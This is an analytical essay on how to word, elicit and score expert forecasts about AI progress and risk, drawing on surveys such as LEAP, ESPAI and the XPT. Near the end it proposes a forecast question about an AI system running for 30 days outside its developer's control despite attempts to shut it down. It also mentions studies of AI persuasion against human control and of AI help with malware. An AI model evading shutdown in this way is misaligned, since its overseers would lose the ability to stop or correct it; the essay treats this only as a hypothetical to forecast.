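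A question that asks for a number can still be too ambiguous to score. LEAP asked forecasters what percentage of weekly instructional hours American schoolchildren would spend using AI tutoring or teaching tools. Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) left the answers out of their analysis in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* because forecasters had read the question in opposite ways.

LEAP's question about FrontierMath, a set of unpublished problems that take expert mathematicians hours or days, is much better. It asked for the highest score that any AI model would reach by certain dates. Under its rules, a harder tier added by the benchmark's developer doesn't count. If the developer changes the existing problems, someone reruns the original set, and if it stops reporting because models score above 90%, outside experts decide. The rules still leave one gap. If a model has trained on the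 problems, the organizers may disqualify its result or adjust it, and the clairvoyant would have to ask by how much.

A question can also pass the test but depend on a source that changes. Panelists forecast the share of US work hours in which people would use generative AI in 2030, to be measured by a later edition of an existing study or by a similar one. They saw a current figure of 2%, and the median expert forecast 18%, a ninefold rise. A newer version of the study gave a range with a midpoint of 4.1%, which makes the same forecast slightly more than a fourfold rise. The revision alone could change a forecast from too high to too low.

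Some interesting questions can't be scored. Murphy and colleagues said from the start that nobody would resolve their question about AI's place on the Technological Richter Scale, because the answer is a matter of opinion. They offered prizes for thoughtful explanations instead.

### Why honest reporting gets the best score

Let p be the reported probability, and let o be 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Two common scores, where lower is better, are:

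Brier score = (p − o)²

Logarithmic score = −ln p if the event happens, −ln(1 − p) if it doesn't

Suppose a forecaster believes there is a 30% chance that a driverless taxi service will open in some city by the end of 2028. The table shows the average score they should expect for four possible answers. It includes a third formula, the plain distance between p and o, which looks just as reasonable:

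| Reported probability | Plain distance | Brier score | Logarithmic score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.30 | 0.30 | Infinite |
| 10% | 0.34 | 0.25 | 0.76 |
| 30% | 0.42 | 0.21 | 0.61 |
| 50% | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.69 |

The Brier and logarithmic scores are both best at 30%, the honest answer. Under plain distance the forecaster does best by answering 0%, so a survey that used it would push everyone toward certainty. For the Brier score a line of algebra shows that this isn't an accident of the example. If the forecaster believes b and reports p, the expected score is:

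b(1 − p)² + (1 − b)p² = b(1 − b) + (p − b)²

The forecaster can't change b(1 − b), and the other term is zero only when p equals b.

Brier and logarithmic scores differ most near 0% and 100%. If an event happens, someone who gave it one chance in a million gets a Brier score of about 1.00, and someone who gave it 1% gets 0.98. Their logarithmic scores are 13.8 and 4.6. The logarithmic score therefore distinguishes small probabilities better, but anyone who answered 0%, as many ESPAI respondents did, gets an infinite penalty if the event happens.

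For a whole curve of arrival dates, the usual choice is the continuous ranked probability score:

CRPS = ∫ (F(t) − H(t))² dt

The outcome H(t) is 0 before the event and 1 afterward, and the score is the sum of the Brier scores for "by year t" over every year. Suppose a milestone arrives in 2030. A forecaster who was certain of 2040 scores 10, one point for each year of error. Another who put half the probability on 2030 and half on 2040 scores 0.5² × 10, or 2.5. Analysts can start scoring before the milestone arrives, because each year without it counts against people who expected it sooner. They can also stop the sum at a fixed year, so they can score forecasts of milestones that never arrive.

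LEAP usually asks forecasters for the values that a quantity has a 25%, 50% and 75% chance of not exceeding, and scores each one separately. For the 25% value, it penalizes an overestimate three times as heavily as an underestimate of the same size. Forecasters therefore get the best expected score by giving their honest 25% value, the point that they think the true value is three times as likely to be above as below.

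A survey's prizes can undo all this. Murphy and colleagues note that large prizes for the top performers can encourage extreme forecasts. In a contest of a hundred similar people, someone who reports honestly will probably finish near the middle. If they exaggerate, they will usually do badly but have a better chance of finishing first.

### How little one outcome reveals

Proper scores reward honesty on average, but it can take a great many questions for the average to become clear. Suppose one forecaster gives an event a 2% chance, another gives it 10%, and it doesn't happen. Their Brier scores are 0.0004 and 0.01, so the 2% forecaster does better, since lower is better. But the outcome was only 1.09 times as likely under the 2% forecast as under the 10% forecast (0.98 / 0.90). An observer who started out undecided between the two forecasters should now be 52% confident in the one who said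 2%.

If one forecaster gave 2% and another gave 10% for each of a long series of unrelated events, and 2% was right each time, it would take nearly 60 events on average before the evidence favored the 2% forecaster by 20 to 1. An event that happens is stronger evidence than one that doesn't. It favors the 10% forecaster by 5 to 1, although 2% may still have been the better estimate.

In 2022, superforecasters in the XPT gave AI a 2.3% chance of reaching gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and specialists gave it 8.6%. AI systems did so in July 2025. On this question, the result favors the specialists' forecast by nearly 4 to 1, even though they too had thought it very unlikely.

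### The 23% chance of rapid progress

LEAP's first wave described three scenarios for what AI could do by the end of 2030. In the slow one, AI can handle about half of the freelance software jobs that take an experienced person eight hours, and household robots can load a dishwasher in some homes. In the moderate one, AI can do almost all such jobs of up to five days, and robots can work in any American home. In the rapid one, AI can write a novel worthy of a Pulitzer Prize and compress years of research into days, weeks or months.

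Experts estimated what percentage of LEAP panelists would choose each scenario, at the end of 2030, as the best match for AI's progress. Their average answers were 28% for slow and 23% for rapid. In the first version of the report, in November 2025, Murphy and colleagues wrote that the average expert saw a 23% chance of the rapid scenario. A footnote described the question as the probability that panelists would choose that scenario. These are three different questions, and a consistent person would answer them differently.

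A critic showed this with an expert who believes there is a 23% chance of rapid progress. The expert thinks the panel's most common choice will be "rapid" with 90% probability if progress really is rapid, and with 20% probability if it isn't. The overall probability that "rapid" will be the most common choice is:

0.23 × 0.90 + 0.77 × 0.20 = 0.36

The expert should therefore answer 36%, though their own belief is 23%. If they thought the panel had only a 10% chance of getting it wrong either way, they should answer 28%.

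LEAP actually asked for a share of the panel, which the critic illustrated with a panel of 57. The expert expects 49 people to choose "rapid" if progress is rapid, and 13 if it isn't. LEAP scores forecasts of this type by squared error, for which the best answer is the average:

0.23 × 49 + 0.77 × 13 = 21.3 people, or 37% of the panel

The critic gave 20 people and 35%, which is slightly off. If LEAP used plain distance, the best answer would be the more likely of the two outcomes, 13 people or 23%, instead of the critic's 11 people and 20%. The slips don't affect the argument:

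| What the expert is forecasting | Best answer |
|---|---|
| Whether progress will be rapid | 23% |
| Whether "rapid" will be the panel's most common choice | 36% |
| The share of the panel that will choose "rapid", scored by squared error | 37% |
| The same share, scored by plain distance | 23% |

The calculation also works in reverse. If panelists answered the question as written, and expected 90% of the panel to choose "rapid" if progress was rapid and 20% if it wasn't, an answer of 23% would mean they gave rapid progress only about a 4% chance. If they misread it as a question about their own beliefs, the same answer would mean they gave it a 23% chance. One superforecaster later admitted misreading it, but nobody knows how many panelists did.

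### The criticisms and the correction

Yarrow Bouchard began the debate with a different objection in *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey* (2025), arguing that the "slow" scenario is itself very ambitious, "either nearly AGI or AGI outright". Panelists who expect AI to stagnate have no option that matches their view, and the label "slow" may suggest that this scenario is the least anyone should expect. As evidence that progress could be slower, Bouchard pointed out that the forecasting site Metaculus didn't expect a reliable household robot until mid-2032. Partition dependence, the tendency for people's probabilities to change with how the outcomes are divided into options, may also have affected the answers.

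Bouchard also pointed out that the report had dropped the words "best matching". A world with only half the feats in the rapid scenario could still be closer to that scenario than to the moderate one, so the rapid scenario is more likely to be the best match than to come true in full.

The third criticism was that a share of votes isn't a probability. Bouchard imagined asking what percentage of volcanologists will say in 2050 that a certain Icelandic volcano has erupted. The true figure will be close to 0% or 100%. Someone who thinks an eruption has a 51% chance and wants to give the most likely result would have to answer 100%.

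One of the report's authors replied to Bouchard, immediately accepted the point about "best matching" and promised to revise the text, but defended most of the rest. The author argued that panelists could understand that "slow" also covered anything slower, and that adding scenarios would have made the survey longer and the answers worse. Some panelists had made the opposite complaint, that AI had already achieved the slow scenario. A vote in 2030 also gives the organizers something to score, whereas people may still not agree by then on whether progress was rapid. The institute later corrected the report, which now says that the average expert thinks 23% of LEAP panelists will choose the rapid scenario.

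The correction clarifies what the experts were asked, but it doesn't show how likely they think rapid progress is. Asking about the vote makes sense because the answer can be scored, but that does not justify reporting the answer as a probability of rapid progress. LEAP could also have asked panelists for their own probability and left that answer unscored.

Nobody has tested whether a lower "slow" scenario would change the answers, so the size of any anchoring effect is unknown. Recent progress in mathematics has also complicated the objection. In the slow scenario, AI rarely finds new solutions to difficult problems, and scientific breakthroughs remain almost entirely human. But by the end of November 2026, AI had solved two of the most famous open problems in mathematics. The scenario may have been too ambitious about robots and too modest about research, and LEAP gives no rule for weighing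 one against the other. The question still passes the clairvoyance test because the result of a vote is a fact, but the voters in 2030 will have to decide how to interpret the question.

### Judges and other forecasters as the answer key

The XPT asked when the philosopher Nick Bostrom would affirm that AGI exists, which left the definition of AGI to him. This question also passes the clairvoyance test, and the organizers didn't have to write a long definition. But it rewards forecasters for knowing how demanding Bostrom is and for guessing whether he would announce a verdict promptly. For dates late in the century, they also have to consider whether Bostrom, who was born in 1973, will be alive to give one.

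When a panel decides the answer, the result depends less on one person's tastes and health than it would with a single judge. LEAP's question about AGI uses a majority vote, and its question about the Millennium Prize problems has five mathematicians judge how much an AI contributed. Forecasters still have an incentive to predict how experts' opinions will change. Someone who thinks that experts will keep raising the bar for AGI should give a later date than their own view of the technology implies.

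Reciprocal scoring doesn't need an outcome. The organizers divide forecasters into groups, and people in one group predict the median forecast of another, earning more the closer they come. If everyone expects the other group to think carefully and see the same evidence, the best prediction of its median is a careful estimate of the truth. The XPT used this method for its long-run questions. Murphy and colleagues list it among the methods LEAP may use, and cite a 2021 study led by Karger in which combined expert forecasts of a similar kind proved accurate in hindsight. Forecasts can be checked this way only if the question eventually gets an answer, so such a check can't show that the method works for human extinction.

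The method's main weakness is that it doesn't reward people for being right before everyone else. A forecaster who has strong evidence that a risk is 10% but expects the other group to say 1% scores best by saying 1%. Forecasters may also settle on a well-known number because they expect others to choose it. After the publicity about p(doom) in September 2026, 10% would be an obvious candidate.

### Why nobody can pay out an extinction forecast

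If humanity dies out, nobody is left to pay or collect a prize. A forecaster can collect only if extinction doesn't happen, and in that case the best answer was 0%. A proper scoring rule therefore stops being proper when one of the two outcomes cancels the payment.

Humanity's survival would also be very weak evidence about which forecasters were right. The XPT's specialists put the chance of extinction by AI before 2030 at 0.02%, and its superforecasters put it at 0.0001%. If people are still here in 2030, that will favor the superforecasters' estimate by a factor of only 1.0002.

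Paying the pessimist in advance avoids the first problem. In 2017 the economist Bryan Caplan gave $100 to Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, who promised to pay back $200, adjusted for inflation, if AI hadn't ended the world before 2030. Ignoring interest, the bet favors Yudkowsky if the risk is above 50%. But if he could earn 3% a year above inflation, the $100 would grow to $147 in 13 years, and the bet would favor him at any risk above 27%. The bet is also a loan, so its terms depend on interest rates and on how far Caplan trusts Yudkowsky to repay.

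### Short-run questions as a substitute

Researchers can score forecasters on questions that resolve soon, and give more weight to the long-run forecasts of those who do well. *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* scored the tournament's participants on 38 questions that had resolved by mid-2025, and found that superforecasters and specialists performed about equally well overall. The two groups' median probabilities of extinction by AI before 2100 had differed by a factor of about eight, and the near-term scores give no reason to prefer either estimate.

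Short-run scores reward knowledge of the next few years, and those years may be a poor guide to later ones. A good record can even be misleading. Murphy and colleagues took members of the public whose accuracy they knew from other studies and compared that accuracy with their LEAP forecasts. On the Millennium Prize question, the less accurate forecasters tended to predict faster progress, though the correlation was weak. Weighting those forecasts by past accuracy would have moved the combined forecast away from what happened.

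### AI and the Millennium Prize problems

The Clay Mathematics Institute chose seven Millennium Prize problems in 2000 and offered $1 million for each. When LEAP asked its panel about them in late summer 2025, only one had been solved. Panelists estimated the probability that AI would "solve or substantially assist in solving" another by the end of 2027, 2030 and 2040. The median expert gave 20% for 2030, and the middle half of experts gave between 10% and 50%. For 2040, the median was 60%.

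About a year later, OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) presented a solution by an internal AI system, which proved that the equations for fluid motion can break down in finite time. OpenAI also published a machine-checked version of the proof. On November 20, the Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, found together with the AI model Claude. Williams (2026) reports in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* that the proof was 17 million lines of computer code, and that independent mathematicians confirmed every step the next day with several checking programs.

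So AI has done what LEAP asked about, but it is less clear whether the question will resolve "yes" for 2027. It does so only if there are "credible reports" from the Clay Mathematics Institute that someone has found a solution. If that means an award, 2027 is too early, because the institute considers a solution only after it has been published in a recognized outlet, two more years have passed and mathematicians have generally accepted it. Even if OpenAI's announcement had counted as publication, the earliest date would be September 2028. A prize may also depend on factors unrelated to the mathematics. The Pioneer's *OpenAI says its AI has solved the Navier-Stokes Millennium Prize problem* (2026) notes that the company doesn't intend to claim the money.

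But LEAP's rules mention reports, not awards. In September, Clay Mathematics Institute's *Navier-Stokes Announcement* (2026) said that the problem had "apparently been settled". In December, Clay Mathematics Institute's *Millennium Prize Problems Update* (2026) called the announcement of a verified proof of the Riemann hypothesis a moment of "enormous historic significance", but said that rigorous human understanding was still to come. A lenient judge could accept these statements as reports of a solution, while a strict one would wait for the institute's own verdict. Even a clairvoyant who knew every date could not score the question without knowing which standard LEAP intended.

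The lenient reading is better because the panelists were forecasting what AI could do, not how quickly a prize committee works. Under the strict reading, a very low forecast for 2027 would score well even if the forecaster had no idea how good AI was at mathematics. LEAP could have avoided the ambiguity by using the date a proof became public and allowing several more years to confirm it.

Mathematicians also have to decide whether the AI's help was "substantial". LEAP counts it as substantial if most of the five judges agree that the AI's part was original and important, and that people probably couldn't have produced it without the AI. This should be easy to judge for the Navier–Stokes proof, which OpenAI's system produced. It would have been much harder if the AI had supplied one key step in a long human proof.

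If the question resolves "yes" for 2030, these are the scores for forecasts across the middle half of the experts:

| Forecast for 2030 | Brier score | Logarithmic score |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.81 | 2.30 |
| 20% (the median) | 0.64 | 1.61 |
| 50% | 0.25 | 0.69 |

The forecasts for 2040 will score better, but they aren't a second test, because the same proof decides both. The early date also matters, because someone who gave 20% by 2030 and thought the chance was the same every year would have given only about 4% for the first twelve months.

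ESPAI's respondents did worse on a similar task. In 2023 they expected AI to take 27 years to solve a long-standing open problem in mathematics, and it took three.

### Do early arrivals favor one response format?

In ESPAI, people who named years for set probabilities gave earlier dates than people who gave probabilities for set years, so each milestone that arrives early improves the first group's relative score. A better score doesn't show that naming years captures people's beliefs more faithfully, because if experts expect milestones too late, any distortion that makes their answers earlier will also make them more accurate.

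For HLMI within ten years, the group that gave probabilities had a median of 10%, and the answers of the group that named years implied about 23%. Suppose the two formats produced these two numbers for each of many milestones. The format whose number is closer to the share of milestones that arrive in time gets the better Brier score, so naming years scores better if more than about one in six arrive in time. If 40% did but the experts' real belief was 10%, naming years would score better even though giving probabilities had recorded that belief exactly.

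In the survey on subjective experience in AI, the researchers who gave probabilities had the higher figure for 2034, whereas in ESPAI naming years produced the higher near-term figures. An early arrival would therefore favor giving probabilities in the first survey and naming years in the second, only because those formats happened to produce the higher numbers for the near future.

It is also easy to pick milestones that make experts' forecasts look too late, because newspapers would cover an AI proof of the Riemann hypothesis but rarely report that AI still can't do some task. A fair test has to include every milestone whose deadline has passed. Some forecasts expected progress too early, such as the pace that *AI 2027* set for 2025 and the State of AI Report's prediction about shopping agents.

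Once enough of ESPAI's 39 narrow tasks have been achieved, analysts could use half of them to find the single factor by which each format's predicted waiting times were too long or too short. They could then correct each format's forecasts for the other half by its factor and score the formats again. This correction removes most of the advantage a format gets just from producing earlier dates. The remaining difference in scores would show which format better separates tasks that come soon from those that come late, and better conveys how uncertain people are. Even 39 tasks may be too few, because one advance in AI can make many of them feasible at once.

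## Elicitation designs that make forecasts comparable

Survey designers can make forecasts comparable by changing how they ask for them, without waiting the many years it often takes to find out which forecasts were right. Most of these changes take little effort. ESPAI's extinction question is a good one to start with because almost all of them would improve it.

### ESPAI's extinction question, rewritten

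Respondents to the original question give the probability of "future AI advances causing human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment". The question sets no time horizon and combines two outcomes. AI Impacts chose the broad wording to cover any outcome that would effectively end humanity, but acknowledges that nobody can tell how much of a respondent's probability is for literal extinction.

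A fuller version asks about extinction alone, then about either outcome, and gives four horizons for each. This is how one consistent person might answer in 2027. All the numbers are invented:

| By the end of | Extinction caused by AI | Extinction or permanent loss of power |
|---|---|---|
| 2036 | 0.5% | 1% |
| 2050 | 2% | 5% |
| 2100 | 4% | 10% |
| Ever | 5% | 12% |

Each figure can now be compared with another estimate. The 4% is slightly above the XPT specialists' median of 3% for the same event and date. The 0.5% is less than a twentieth of Evan Hubinger's estimate for about the same period. Asked the original ESPAI question, this person should say 12%, more than twice the median. A journalist could truthfully quote the same researcher as giving 0.5% or 12%, and the table shows why.

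Calendar dates keep their meaning when the survey is repeated, unlike "within 10 years". Showing several dates together matters because people seem to neglect the horizon most when they see only one. The list itself could influence answers, so a small random group should see only the 2100 date.

The next questions are about a condition. How likely is it that no government will stop companies from training more capable AI before 2050? What is the chance of either outcome by 2100 if that is true, and if it isn't? The invented respondent says 60%, 14% and 4%. These agree with the 10% in the table:

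0.6 × 14% + 0.4 × 4% = 10%

Organizers who publish the 14% can print the unconditional 10% next to it. LEAP's organizers had both numbers they needed to do this when they announced 2050 as the date for AGI.

A random third of respondents also name the year in which the chance of either outcome reaches 1%, 5%, 10% and 50%, with "never" as a possible answer. The consistent answers here are 2036, 2050, 2100 and never. If someone writes 2045 for 10% after giving only 5% by 2050, the software shows both answers and asks which is closer to what they think. The organizers should keep the first answers as well as the corrected ones, so that the results can be compared with other surveys, most of which don't allow corrections. It isn't known whether the corrected answers would be more accurate. People with coherent forecasts tend to be more accurate, but pointing out a contradiction may only teach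 someone to hide it. AI Impacts gives each respondent only one format to avoid confusion, and that risk is a good reason to give both formats to only a third of respondents.

### A scale for small probabilities

A respondent's estimate of 0.5% would be lost if the answer box seemed to require whole percentages. A better box accepts either "0.5%" or "1 in 200" and immediately displays the other form, so anyone who types 2% sees that it means 1 in 50. Respondents did not have that check in the experiment where the public's estimate fell from 2% to 1 in 30 million.

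Examples with known odds may help too, if they are spread evenly. *The Improbability Scale* proposes measuring rare events by −log₁₀(p), which rises by one each time the probability falls by a factor of ten. It lists nine events, from rolling a seven with two dice (0.8) to a dangerously close supernova in a given year (8.8). But the list has nothing between 0.8 and 2.3 (roughly 16% and 0.5%), and ESPAI's median extinction probabilities all fall in that gap.

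Coin tosses can provide an example for every level of the probability scale. The chance of getting three heads in a row is 1 in 8, and the chance of seven is 1 in 128. For ten heads, it is about 1 in 1,000, for thirteen 1 in 8,000, for seventeen 1 in 130,000 and for twenty 1 in a million. Coin tosses also don't bring to mind any particular kind of disaster.

AI Impacts doubts that respondents who write 5% have a tiny risk in mind, because rounding a tiny risk to a whole number would give 0% or 1%. Researchers who have thought a lot about the effects of advanced AI give figures similar to or somewhat higher than those from researchers who haven't. Both points make it unlikely that the median would fall as sharply as the public's did, but they don't rule out a drop from 5% to 1%. Giving the new box to a random half of respondents would show whether the median drops.

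### Keeping the old wording

A random quarter of respondents should still get the original question and none of the new ones. Suppose the median answer to the original question was 5% in 2023 and is 6% in 2027, while the median with the new wording is 4% in 2027. Because both 2027 groups answered in the same month, the gap between 6% and 4% comes from the wording, and answers to the original question have risen since 2023. Without the original question, readers would see a fall from 5% to 4% and conclude that researchers had become less worried.

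ESPAI already keeps its wording nearly unchanged and tests new questions by having people think aloud as they answer. *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (Murray, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) shows what can happen without such a test. For this pilot study on AI and cybercrime, the team invited 20 experts to a two-hour workshop. Seven finished, and the team had to discard the answers of two who had misread the question. If two in seven people misread a question, six test interviews have an 87% chance of including at least one person who misreads it.

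### How IDEA works

Even a good questionnaire leaves people to answer alone. Structured protocols let them find out how others understood the question and then answer again. In IDEA, which stands for "investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate", the steps are:

1. Each expert studies the question, asks about anything unclear, and privately gives a first estimate.
2. A facilitator shows the group everyone's estimates. The experts compare how they read the question and what evidence they used, but they don't have to agree.
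3. Each expert privately gives a second estimate.
4. An analyst combines the second estimates mathematically.

*A Practical Guide to Structured Expert Elicitation using the IDEA Protocol* (Hemming, Burgman and colleagues) also specifies how to ask for each estimate. For the probability of an event, experts give the lowest plausible figure, then the highest, and then their best guess. This order keeps the best guess from anchoring the range. The word "plausible" discourages experts from giving a useless range of 0% to 100%.

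For a quantity, such as the number of AI-assisted attacks next year, there is a fourth step. Experts say how sure they are, from 50% to 100%, that the truth lies within their range. Analysts can then put everyone's ranges on the same footing. If L is the lowest figure, B the best guess and c the stated confidence, the lower end of an 80% range is:

B − (B − L) × 80 / c

The upper end is calculated the same way. If someone's best guess is 40 and they are 60% sure the answer is between 20 and 50, the stretched range is about 13 to 53. Stretching the range this way assumes that its width grows in proportion to confidence, which is convenient but arbitrary.

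Hemming and colleagues advise sharing background information only after the first round, because people may anchor on it. The XPT's organizers did the reverse, and their background materials included earlier experts' estimates.

Hemming, Walshe and colleagues (2018), in *Eliciting improved quantitative judgements using the IDEA protocol*, tested IDEA by having 76 people forecast 14 quantities for the Great Barrier Reef, including wind speed, turtle strandings and the commercial catch of coral trout. The participants worked remotely in eight randomly assigned groups. The groups' combined estimates were almost always more accurate than those of individuals, and second-round estimates were more accurate than first-round ones. However, everyone went through the discussion, so some of the improvement may have come from thinking about the question twice. *Bioengineering horizon scan 2020* adds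 that IDEA did well against prediction markets in early studies.

All these tests used questions whose answers became known. For AI forecasts, the strongest reason to use IDEA is that discussion shows where participants interpret a question differently, which is useful even if nobody ever learns the answer.

### Cooke's weights

IDEA can give every expert equal weight. Roger Cooke's method, which dates from the 1980s and 1990s, gives more weight to experts who do well on test questions. The analysts know the answers to these questions, or soon will, but the experts don't. For each question, an expert gives three values and judges that the true answer has a 5%, 50% and 95% chance, respectively, of being at or below them.

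If the expert is well calibrated, about 5% of the true answers will fall below the first value, 45% between the first and second, 45% between the second and third, and 5% above the third. Let pᵢ be these expected shares and sᵢ the actual ones. The mismatch is:

I = Σ sᵢ ln(sᵢ / pᵢ)

The calibration score is the probability that a perfectly calibrated expert would have a mismatch at least this large by bad luck. With N test questions, it is approximately:

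C = P(χ²₃ ≥ 2N × I)

Here χ²₃ is a standard statistical distribution, the chi-squared with three degrees of freedom. These are the scores of three imaginary experts on 20 test questions:

| Below the 5% value | From 5% to 50% | From 50% to 95% | Above the 95% value | Calibration score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9 | 9 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | 7 | 8 | 2 | 0.27 |
| 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 0.00014 |

The third expert's ranges were much too narrow and missed half of the answers. An expert's weight is the calibration score multiplied by a second score that is higher for narrower ranges, but the weight is zero if the calibration score is below a chosen cutoff. Calibration usually determines the weight because calibration scores can differ between experts by a factor of thousands.

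Testing people is useful because the usual signs of expertise are poor guides to how well they judge. Hemming and colleagues cite research from many fields in which experience, education and reputation did not correlate with the quality of judgments under uncertainty. They also cite a review of 73 studies in which weighting people's judgments by their performance improved group judgments further.

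Luck still has a large effect on scores when there are few test questions. Two perfectly calibrated experts could easily score 0.9 and 0.1, which would give one nine times the other's weight by chance.

For AI, it is harder to find test questions that require the same kind of judgment as the forecast itself. Skill at predicting next year's benchmark scores may have little to do with skill at judging the risk of extinction in 2080. Even for nearer events, past accuracy can mislead, as it did on LEAP's Millennium Prize question. Cooke's weights are therefore better suited to questions about AI over the next year or two, and the organizers should also publish the equally weighted result.

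### Structured elicitation in AI risk models

Most recent uses of IDEA for AI are about misuse, especially cybercrime. In the pilot by Murray and colleagues, experts estimated how likely a criminal group was to create malware with an AI model's help, given the hardest puzzle the model could solve. Without AI, the chance was 25%.

The experts soon noticed that the question didn't specify whether the model could solve the puzzle once or consistently, how well defended the victim was, or how long the criminals had. Discussion helped in at least one case, when one expert's estimate for the easiest puzzle fell from 75% to 30%.

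Discussion also produced agreement that could mislead. The experts worked in two groups, and these were their estimates for the fourth of the five puzzles:

| | Before discussion | After discussion |
|---|---|---|
| First group | 55%, 40%, 60% | 60%, 55%, 60% |
| Second group | 35%, 32% | 33%, 33% |

The first group thought that a model that could solve such puzzles would greatly help low-skilled criminals. The second thought that real malware was too messy for puzzles to reveal much. Agreement grew within each group, but the two groups stayed far apart. With only one group, the organizers would have seen a consensus, so an IDEA study needs several groups even when experts are scarce.

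Later that year, Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, filled one of these gaps by stating that a model "can" solve a puzzle if it succeeds more than nine times out of ten. To test whether an expert reviewer would accept numbers uncritically, they also replaced three of twelve probabilities with false ones, each with a false justification. The reviewer objected to all three, which is encouraging, though there was only one reviewer.

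The full method is much more demanding than the pilot. For *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025), the team approached 43 experts, and nine agreed to take part. A model of one type of ransomware attack had ten factors, such as the number of attackers and the chance of getting past a defense. Each factor needed a four-number estimate at each of five levels of AI ability, for a total of up to 200 numbers per expert in each of two rounds.

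Some answers suggest that the experts were overloaded. One expert gave an estimate that was a third of the no-AI baseline, apparently ignoring the baseline. Another gave the same estimate for a factor at every level of AI ability. Both answers may have been considered opinions, but software could have flagged them and asked the experts to confirm them.

Breaking a risk into small parts makes each part easier to think about, but it takes more work, and Murray and colleagues see another drawback. Experts may imagine different ways of carrying out each step, so the combined estimates may describe an attack that makes no sense as a whole. In *AI Persuasion as a Threat to Human Control*, Levy, Yang and Pelrine (2026) surveyed eight experts and concluded that the best questions have an intermediate level of detail.

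Organizers can reach more people by leaving out live discussion. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, 272 experts rated risks in three monthly rounds. Before answering again, they saw charts of everyone's ratings and the anonymous reasons for them. This is a reasonable compromise for a large panel, but participants can't ask each other what a written comment means.

### What the better questions cost

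The rewritten extinction question needs up to 15 answers instead of one, and the scorable event suggested below adds three more. ESPAI participants have about 15 minutes, so the survey would have to drop other questions or show each person fewer topics.

Suppose only one in six of the 2,637 people who answered an extinction question in 2023, or about 440 people, had seen the full set. Judging by the spread of the original answers, the margin of error on the mean would be about 2.3 percentage points, compared with 1.3 for the 1,321 people who saw the main wording. The larger margin is worth accepting, because a precise average is of little use when nobody knows which period it covers.

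Structured protocols are much harder to run. Murray and colleagues report that one risk model takes up to a month of part-time work from each expert, and Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*, say that people who understand both AI and a field such as biology or cybersecurity are very rare. If only experts with time to spare agree to take part, the panel may also be less representative than the respondents to a quick survey. Hanea, Hemming and Nane (2022), in *Uncertainty Quantification with Experts*, describe the design of any elicitation as a compromise between best practice and such practical limits. A sensible approach is to send thousands of researchers a short questionnaire and save IDEA for the few questions on which they disagree most.

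### Keeping some questions that nobody can score

A precise question can also miss what people want to know. The experts in the malware pilot knew exact details of the puzzles, such as how many minutes the fastest human team had needed, but they still disagreed by almost a factor of two about what those details meant for crime. Asking about benchmarks instead of catastrophe would make the forecasts easy to score but would not resolve that disagreement.

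AI Impacts gives two reasons for asking researchers directly about extinction even though their guesses may be unreliable. First, people have often claimed that nobody working in AI is worried about it, and only a direct question can show whether that is true. Second, governments must act on some guess about the future whether they regulate AI or leave it alone, and the stated guesses of many informed people are often better than the unstated guesses of a few officials. Both reasons hold even if the numbers are inaccurate, as long as the organizers present the answers as beliefs rather than as forecasts with a track record.

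Direct questions and scorable ones work best together. A suitable scorable event might be that, by the end of 2030, an AI system has run for 30 days on computers outside its developer's control despite attempts to shut it down, as judged by most of a panel of five named experts. Respondents give its probability and then say what the chance of extinction or permanent loss of power by 2100 would be if it happens and if it doesn't. Suppose the invented respondent answers 20%, 18% and 8%. These again fit the overall figure:

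0.2 × 18% + 0.8 × 8% = 10%

In 2031 the organizers can score the 20% forecast and ask the same person again about 2100. If the event has happened and the answer is still 10%, rather than the 18% the person gave for that case, either something reassuring has also happened or the 18% never described the person's thinking well. Asking again tests whether people change their minds in the way they said they would, though not whether the 10% was right.

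### Can AI forecasters test the wording?

Testing every variation on people would use up the few experts willing to answer, so AI forecasters are an obvious alternative. Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, reports that they now equal or beat top humans on ordinary forecasting questions, whereas hiring a team of superforecasters costs thousands of dollars and takes weeks. An AI model can also answer a second wording in a fresh session with no memory of the first, which a person can't do.

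*Scalable Delphi* (2026) automates the whole procedure, with AI agents as both the experts and the mediator. Since all the instructions are written down, researchers can change one of them and run the panel again.

The evidence on consistency is mixed. In 2024, Daniel Paleka and colleagues built automatic tests that detect contradictions, such as giving each of two rival parties a 60% chance of winning the same election. AI forecasters with fewer contradictions tended to be more accurate. Murray and colleagues found that an AI estimator's answers stayed within 3.6 percentage points of each other when they described the same AI model's ability by its score on one benchmark or another. They call this consistent, but experts in their earlier pilot thought AI models of the time raised criminals' chances by only 5 to 10 points, so a 3.6-point gap can matter.

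*Prompt Engineering Large Language Models' Forecasting Capabilities* (2025) tested many instructions, including warnings against anchoring on initial values and against favoring round numbers. These small changes rarely improved accuracy. The forecasts may still have changed, since two different sets of forecasts can be equally accurate. Jackson and colleagues cite research in which different AI models gave inconsistent estimates, so results from one model may not hold for another.

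AI forecasters are weaker on some of the questions that matter here. According to Alexander, the Forecasting Research Institute found about a year earlier that AI forecasters did significantly worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones. They also underestimate AI progress, as top human forecasters do. In the summer of 2026, both groups gave AI only a 5% chance of solving a Millennium Prize problem that year. For estimates of AI risk, Jackson and colleagues also worry about circularity, because the estimator is the same kind of system as the one being assessed.

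An inaccurate forecaster can still help test survey wording, because the test depends on the difference between its answers to two wordings. If an AI forecaster gives different dates for "every task" and "every occupation", and explains that only one definition assumes science continues without disruption, the designers can fix that flaw before anyone takes the survey.

Predicting human mistakes is harder, and better forecasting ability may even make a model worse at it. A perfectly consistent forecaster would answer 2% in one format and 1 in 50 in the other, so the designers would never learn that people answer 1 in 30 million in the second. AI models could stand in for human respondents only if they made the same errors for the same wordings. Published experiments are a poor test of this because their results are probably in the models' training data. A fair test would have AI models answer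 both versions of a new survey before any people do, then compare the gap between the models' answers to the two versions with the gap between people's answers.
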